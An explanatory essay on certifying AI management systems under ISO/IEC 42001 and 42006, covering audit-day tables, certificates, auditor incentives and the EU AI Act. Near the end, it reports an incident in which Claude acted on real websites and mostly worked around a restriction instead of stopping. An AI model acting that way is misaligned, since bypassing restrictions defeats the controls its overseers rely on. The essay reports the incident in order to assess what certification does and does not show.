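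ISO/IEC 42006 adds little to the existing rules for the certification decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires the decision-maker to be someone who did not take part in the audit. It also requires the certifier to verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one the certifier need only accept the client's plan to correct it. If the certifier can't verify a major correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. ISO/IEC 42006 mainly extends the competence rules to the people who review the report, make the decision or hear appeals. The decision-maker's knowledge can be more general if a different employee reviews the report.

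### Surveillance

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in recertification years, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must also adapt its surveillance to the client's AI risks and justify its surveillance programme. The audit report must identify the current version of the statement of applicability and any significant changes.

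Annex A adds a stronger rule for high-risk or sensitive AI, which requires the certifier to agree with the client on extra surveillance linked to the client's own monitoring. This can be extra audits, or measurements that show when something has changed. The Pune company already receives pass rates from its customers every quarter, so a ratio below 0.80 would be an obvious trigger. The certifier would then assess whether to look more closely, without waiting for the next annual audit.

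### How long the audit takes

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to calculate audit time and record their reasons, but it has no table of days. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 provides one, and the annex is binding. NABCB's checklist includes the clause that requires certifiers to use Annex A but omits the annex. The audit firm Sensiba publishes part of the table, and its figures match those in the draft Japanese edition, JSA's *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*. The final edition, JSA's *AI マネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (2026), keeps the technical content of ISO/IEC 42006 unchanged.

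The table gives the starting figure for an initial audit in auditor days of eight hours:

| People involved in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 16–25 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |

If all 30 people at the Pune company work on its AI, its initial audit time as a producer starts at 8.5 days. Annex A sets annual surveillance at about one third of the initial time, the same fraction Tamura gives.

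8.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.8

8.5 + 2 × (8.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 14.2

Certification and two surveillance audits therefore take about 14.2 days. LRQA normally visits every six months, so it would presumably split each year's 2.8 days between two visits. If the company has several roles, the initial audit starts at 11.5 days and the total rises to about 19.2. Recertification should take at least two thirds of the time a new initial audit would need, or about 5.7 days for the producer.

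These are only starting figures, because Annex A doesn't allow certifiers to use the table alone. They must adjust for the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, high-risk or sensitive systems, third-party contracts and controls in the statement of applicability. Annex B, which is not binding, offers two methods.

One method adds days to the audit time according to the company's circumstances. The Pune company works under Indian and British rules, and the second framework adds 1 day. Its meeting scheduler adds 0.5 to 1 day because it is a different type of AI system. It is less clear how much the CV tool adds, because Annex B suggests 0.5 to 2 days for a high-risk system, but its worked example adds nothing for a medical imaging firm's only high-risk system. With few outside contracts and no extra controls, the initial audit comes to between 10 and 12.5 days.

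The other method scores the business and its AI systems, then adjusts the starting figure by −30% to +100%. The Pune company applies all the standard controls, relies somewhat on a supplier, and has few AI systems, one of them high-risk. That puts it in the middle band on both scores, where the adjustment is zero, so the audit stays at 8.5 days. Ireland's national certifier, NSAI, also uses scores and percentages, and explains its calculation to clients before they sign.

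So two certifiers could follow Annex B faithfully and differ by up to four days on the same client. A company comparing quotations should ask for the calculation as well as the price.

The total also includes planning and report writing. Annex A recommends that on-site auditing take up at least 70% of the calculated time, or about six of the 8.5 days. "On-site" here includes remote auditing of the client, so auditors could meet the recommendation without visiting Pune.

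### Making the audit shorter

One way for a client to get a cheaper audit is to report a lower headcount. If the Pune company reports 25 people instead of 30, its starting figure for audit time falls from 8.5 days to 7. Over the initial audit and two surveillance audits, that saves 2.5 days.

The definition of headcount allows some of this. Annex A counts employees and contract staff involved in the AI life cycle, adjusts for hours only when people work part-time, and leaves out external service providers. Sensiba instead advises including third-party vendors, which would lengthen the audit, and counting only the AI-related hours of staff with mixed duties, which would shorten it. If all 30 people spent half their time on AI, Sensiba's method would give a headcount of 15 and a starting figure of 6 days.

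In an example in Annex B, a company with 10,500 employees uses AI to track everyone's working time and efficiency, but the certifier counts only 427 people as involved in the AI life cycle. This gives a starting figure of 11 days, whereas counting everyone would give 18.5. It is reasonable not to count being tracked as work on AI, but this means the number of people affected doesn't directly influence the starting figure.

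Narrowing the scope can save more audit time. If the Pune company sought certification only for its meeting scheduler and the eight people who work on it, the table would give 5 days, and no time would be added for a high-risk system. The rules on scope make it difficult to exclude an awkward part of an AI system, such as the text extraction model, but they less clearly prevent a company from leaving out a whole product.

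Several rules limit how far a certifier can go along with this. It must use a documented, reproducible method and should treat the adjusted result as a minimum. It can divide the days among its auditors but can't reduce the total, and it needs written reasons for any departure from the calculation. Stage 1 is a good time to compare the reported headcount with organisation charts and interviews, and Annex A lets the certifier change the audit time if it finds a different scope or more complexity. After certification, the client must report significant changes, and LRQA lists a change in headcount among those that require a formal request.

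Annex A doesn't set out how to verify the headcount, so the figure's accuracy depends largely on whether the certifier checks the client's number and whether an accreditation assessor checks the certifier's. In Japan, the basis for the assessor's check is explicit, because the accreditation body ISMS-AC's *ＡＩＭＳ認証機関認定基準及び指針* (2025) adopts ISO/IEC 42006, including all the annexes, as its criteria. An assessor working from NABCB's checklist also needs a copy of Annex A, since the checklist alone doesn't show whether 8.5 days was the correct starting figure.

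## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can and cannot show

The Pune company passes its audit and sends the London bank a copy of its certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prescribes most of the certificate's contents and ISO/IEC 42006 adds a few items, so the bank can check much from the certificate alone. It has to ask the certification body, the accreditation body or the company about the rest.

### Reading the certificate

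The certificate has to show the certifier's name, address and mark. An accreditation symbol is optional under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and a symbol alone doesn't show that the certifier is accredited for AI, since a firm long accredited for ISO 9001 may have no such accreditation. The bank should look up the certifier in the accreditation body's directory and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state whether anyone has assessed the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006, so the bank has to ask.

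The bank can see from the scope which activities, products and services the certificate covers, and at which sites. A scope is much easier to use if it names services than if it only describes techniques. Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, names the four services in the certification that Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in November 2024: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, so a customer of any other AWS service knows to ask further. AENOR's *Certificado del Sistema de Gestión de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a Spanish certificate for the technology company Izertis, covers the development and deployment of AI solutions based on machine learning, deep learning and large language models, at one site in Gijón and one in Madrid. A customer can't tell from that description whether a particular product is included.

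The Izertis certificate also refers to the statement of applicability in force on the date of issue. ISO/IEC 42006, which came out later, requires a certificate to state the version of that document. This helps because two companies can hold certificates with the same wording but have excluded very different controls. With a version number, the bank can ask the Pune company for the same document the auditors used and see whether the company excluded, say, the controls on suppliers.

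A certificate can become invalid before its expiry date. A certifier has to suspend certification if, for example, the client seriously fails to meet the requirements or refuses a surveillance audit. During a suspension, which normally lasts no more than six months, the certification is temporarily invalid, but the copy in the bank's files looks the same. The bank should therefore write to the certifier to check. ISO/IEC 17021-1 obliges certifiers to confirm a certificate's status, standard and scope to anyone who asks, with rare exceptions for reasons such as security.

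### Why the certificate is no product label

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to include a statement that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". This builds on an older rule in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids clients to put a management system mark on a product or its packaging, or to use the mark in any way that people could take as a sign of product conformity.

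The Pune company may write on its website that a named certifier has certified its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. It may not call the CV tool "ISO-certified", and a certification mark on the tool's login screen would be hard to justify. If the company does either, the certifier must act, with options ranging from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate. At surveillance audits, the certifier also checks how the company uses the mark.

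The required statement guards against a buyer's most likely mistake, which is to treat the certificate as a judgment of the CV tool.

### Certificates from before ISO/IEC 42006

AWS announced its certification eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Anthropic (2025) announced its own on 13 January 2025, naming Schellman as the certifier and ANAB as the body that accredited Schellman. Both companies describe their certificates as accredited, which raises the question of what rules the accreditation bodies were applying.

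Before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, accreditation bodies assessed certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and any requirements of their own for AI. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and 15 certification bodies had applied by the time ANSI published its undated article *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes a pilot that the Standards Council of Canada began before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. The council then used the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certifier, MHM Advisory. Britain was slower, and in July 2024 UKAS had six applicants for its pilot and hoped to start assessments that autumn, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), which lists the unfinished ISO/IEC 42006 among the possible constraints.

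| Accreditation body | Before July 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| ANAB, United States | Programme open from January 2024 | Lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025 among its requirements |
| Standards Council of Canada | First accreditation, against the draft | Assesses new applicants against the published text and is moving MHM Advisory to it |
| UKAS, Britain | Pilot | First accreditation (BSI), announced by November 2025 |
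| ISMS-AC, Japan | | Adopted ISO/IEC 42006 in its 2025 criteria |
| NABCB, India | | Checklist of April 2026 includes ISO/IEC 42006 |

The entry for ANAB comes from ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, which also lists ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59. Sartoretto gives no deadline for MHM Advisory's move to the final text. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) calls BSI's accreditation the world's first and mentions ISO/IEC 17021-1 but not ISO/IEC 42006. BSI can't have been first, since Schellman was already accredited when it certified Anthropic. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) says instead that BSI was the first body UKAS accredited for this work, and that it also holds a Dutch accreditation. ANAB accredited BSI later, on 10 March 2026, according to BSI (2026).

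An early certificate still has value because the basic audit procedure was the same. But the minimum criteria for auditors and the table of audit days came only with ISO/IEC 42006, so an outsider has less idea how much AI expertise and time went into the audit. A later surveillance audit only partly makes up for this, because it doesn't have to cover the whole system. Patil reports that AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Recertification, which comes in 2027 or early 2028 for the earliest certificates, is a better time for a customer to ask whether the certifier calculated the audit time under Annex A.

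### How many certificates there are

ISO's yearly survey of certificates first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards surveyed as of 31 December 2025. The three standards with the most certificates are ISO 9001 on quality (1,611,729), ISO 14001 on the environment (739,390) and ISO 45001 on safety at work (599,532).

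3,280,000 − (1,611,729 + 739,390 + 599,532) ≈ 329,000

All the other standards, including the long-established one for information security, share those 329,000 or so certificates, so AI management can account for only a small part of the total. The survey counts only certificates from certifiers with a recognised accreditation, so it can't show how large the unaccredited part of the market is.

DIGIT (2025) reports that BSI presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a way to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns about cheap offers from certifiers without accreditation. Both firms sell accredited certification, but the warning is sound. ISO/IEC 42006 helps buyers distinguish accredited certifiers from unaccredited ones, but only if they check.

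### Processes and samples

The most serious objection to these certificates is that auditors examine how an organisation works, not how its models behave. They rely on a sample of interviews, observed activities and records. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client, both at the closing meeting and in the report, that sampling brings uncertainty.

Some invented numbers show how much uncertainty. Suppose the Pune company made 40 releases in a year, and two of them went out without the managing director's approval although the pass-rate ratio was below 0.80. An auditor who picks five releases at random will miss both with a probability of

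(35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 0.76

Checking ten releases lowers the figure to 0.56. But if 20 of the 40 releases had lacked a required approval, a sample of five would miss all of them only about 2% of the time. An audit is therefore much more likely to find a procedure that nobody follows than an occasional lapse. With AI, one lapse can matter a great deal, because a faulty release may process every application for months.

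Under ISO/IEC 42006, one objective of the audit is to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its management system, which partly answers the objection about behaviour. The auditor has to look at the results if the Pune company's objectives include a ratio of at least 0.80 in every release, but has nothing to measure if they include only "promoting fairness". How closely an audit examines the CV tool's behaviour therefore depends mostly on what the company committed itself to, which is another reason for the bank to ask for the objectives as well as the certificate.

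Alongside its audits of management systems, the Canadian pilot directly reviewed individual AI products and services under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. One lesson, Sartoretto writes, was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme for the sector, with criteria an auditor can test and rules for sampling. She compares this to food safety and certified timber. For a hiring tool, such a scheme could specify the minimum pass-rate ratio and the test data, both of which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company.

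The certificate also does not establish that a company obeys the law. Auditors have to determine whether the management system can ensure that the company meets its legal duties, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know the law on AI. But NABCB's checklist reproduces a note from ISO/IEC 17021-1 that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". At the Pune company, auditors would check that someone keeps track of British discrimination law and acts on changes, but they would not give an opinion on whether a ratio of 0.85 is lawful.

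### Who pays the auditor

The client chooses the certifier and can switch to another, so a strict certifier risks losing business. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when that incentive changes.

Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit environmental audits, and the plants normally choose and pay the auditors. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a two-year trial of a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other 240 plants kept the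 usual arrangement.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In response, plants under the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors whom the client chooses and pays can misreport on a large scale, but it is less informative about ISO/IEC 42001. The new system changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much the change in payment mattered compared with the repeat measurements. Someone else can also check a particulate reading the next day, whereas it is harder to expose an AI auditor who accepts thin evidence that a review took place. And the plants had to be audited, but a company that disliked its randomly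 assigned AI auditor could give up certification.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 guards against pressure from clients by requiring certifiers to separate the certification decision from the audit and to consult interested parties about threats to their impartiality. Both safeguards help, but the person who makes the decision works for the same firm as the auditors and depends on the same revenue. After a surveillance audit without serious problems, the certifier may even keep the certificate in force on the audit team leader's conclusion alone.

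Accreditation is the stronger reply, because assessors from outside the firm read the certifier's files and watch some of its audits. Certifiers pay accreditation bodies for this, so the payment problem recurs, but it is milder because no single client's certificate is at stake. Independent repeat audits are the part of the Gujarat system most worth copying, and accreditation assessors don't normally do them. They would be feasible for the CV tool, since a second team could rerun the pass-rate test on the same applications and compare the ratio with the one in the first auditor's notes.

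### Private reports and public complaints

The bank sees the certificate, but not the audit report or the nonconformities it lists. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats nearly everything a certifier learns about a client as confidential. This is reasonable, since clients would show auditors much less if competitors could read the results. But the certifier may disclose information with the client's written consent. The bank can also ask the Pune company for the report, or at least for the list of nonconformities and corrections, and make providing it a condition of the contract.

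A rejected applicant has no such leverage but can complain to the certifier, which must have a process for complaints about its clients. The certifier must consider whether the client's management system is working, and can make an unannounced visit to investigate. People who were not previously involved must make or approve the decision, and the complainant should normally hear the result. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to review its records of complaints during surveillance.

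This complaints process is hard to start, because a job applicant has to know that software rejected her, who made it and who certified the maker. The certifier, the client and the complainant also decide together whether to publish anything about the outcome, so the next customer may never hear about even a justified complaint. Complaints from employers and trade unions are more likely to reveal a pattern, because they see many applications.

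### A certified laboratory and its incident report

Anthropic's certificate is a useful case because the company has also published a detailed account of things going wrong. Its January 2025 announcement lists rigorous testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its management system. The announcement does not give the scope and refers readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, shows the standard and a date of 21 October 2025 but not the scope or the certifier, so readers have to consult the certificate itself to learn what it covers.

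*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The auditors certified a management system about 21 months earlier and made no promise about what later models would do, so it would be wrong to conclude that the audit failed. Whether they should have looked at internal evaluations depends on the scope. A working management system is also supposed to detect incidents, investigate them and correct their causes. The October report describes at least some of that, so one could just as well cite the report in the system's favour.

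The case does show that certification doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as intended. If the scope includes this work, the next auditors can examine how long the incidents took to detect, whether the risk assessment had covered the possibility of models acting on live websites, and whether the new restriction is still in place. A customer could ask Anthropic whether its certifier has looked into these points.

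### The position in EU law

The German hospital cannot rely on the Pune company's certificate to show that the software complies with the AI Act. The Act classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk and sets requirements for the system itself, including its data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system with prescribed contents, such as procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities. Under Article 43, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which it normally carries out itself for a hiring tool.

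Under Article 40, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet such requirements, but only those the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, so it is not a close match for Article 17. The European standards committee on AI, JTC 21, has drafted a separate standard for that article, prEN 18286. Much of the Pune company's paperwork would still be useful for meeting that standard.

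ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, in March 2026, according to *March 2026* (2026), an article by the standards seller iTeh. The letters EN mean that the European standards organisations have adopted the text, but they do not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42006 is now going through the same adoption process. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) lists a public enquiry from 11 August to 10 October 2026 and a later formal vote. The German draft appeared on 24 July, with comments due by 24 September, according to DIN (2026). If the vote succeeds, national standards bodies across Europe will publish the same text as their own standard, and accreditation bodies will have a common European reference for assessing certifiers. German certifiers will also have an official version in German.

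The adoption would neither require anyone to seek certification nor stop unaccredited firms from selling it. It also would not turn certifiers into notified bodies, which member states designate under the AI Act's own criteria to assess certain high-risk systems. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply to the CV tool, the hospital should ask the Pune company for its EU declaration of conformity and check for the CE marking, a kind of product label that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot authorise.
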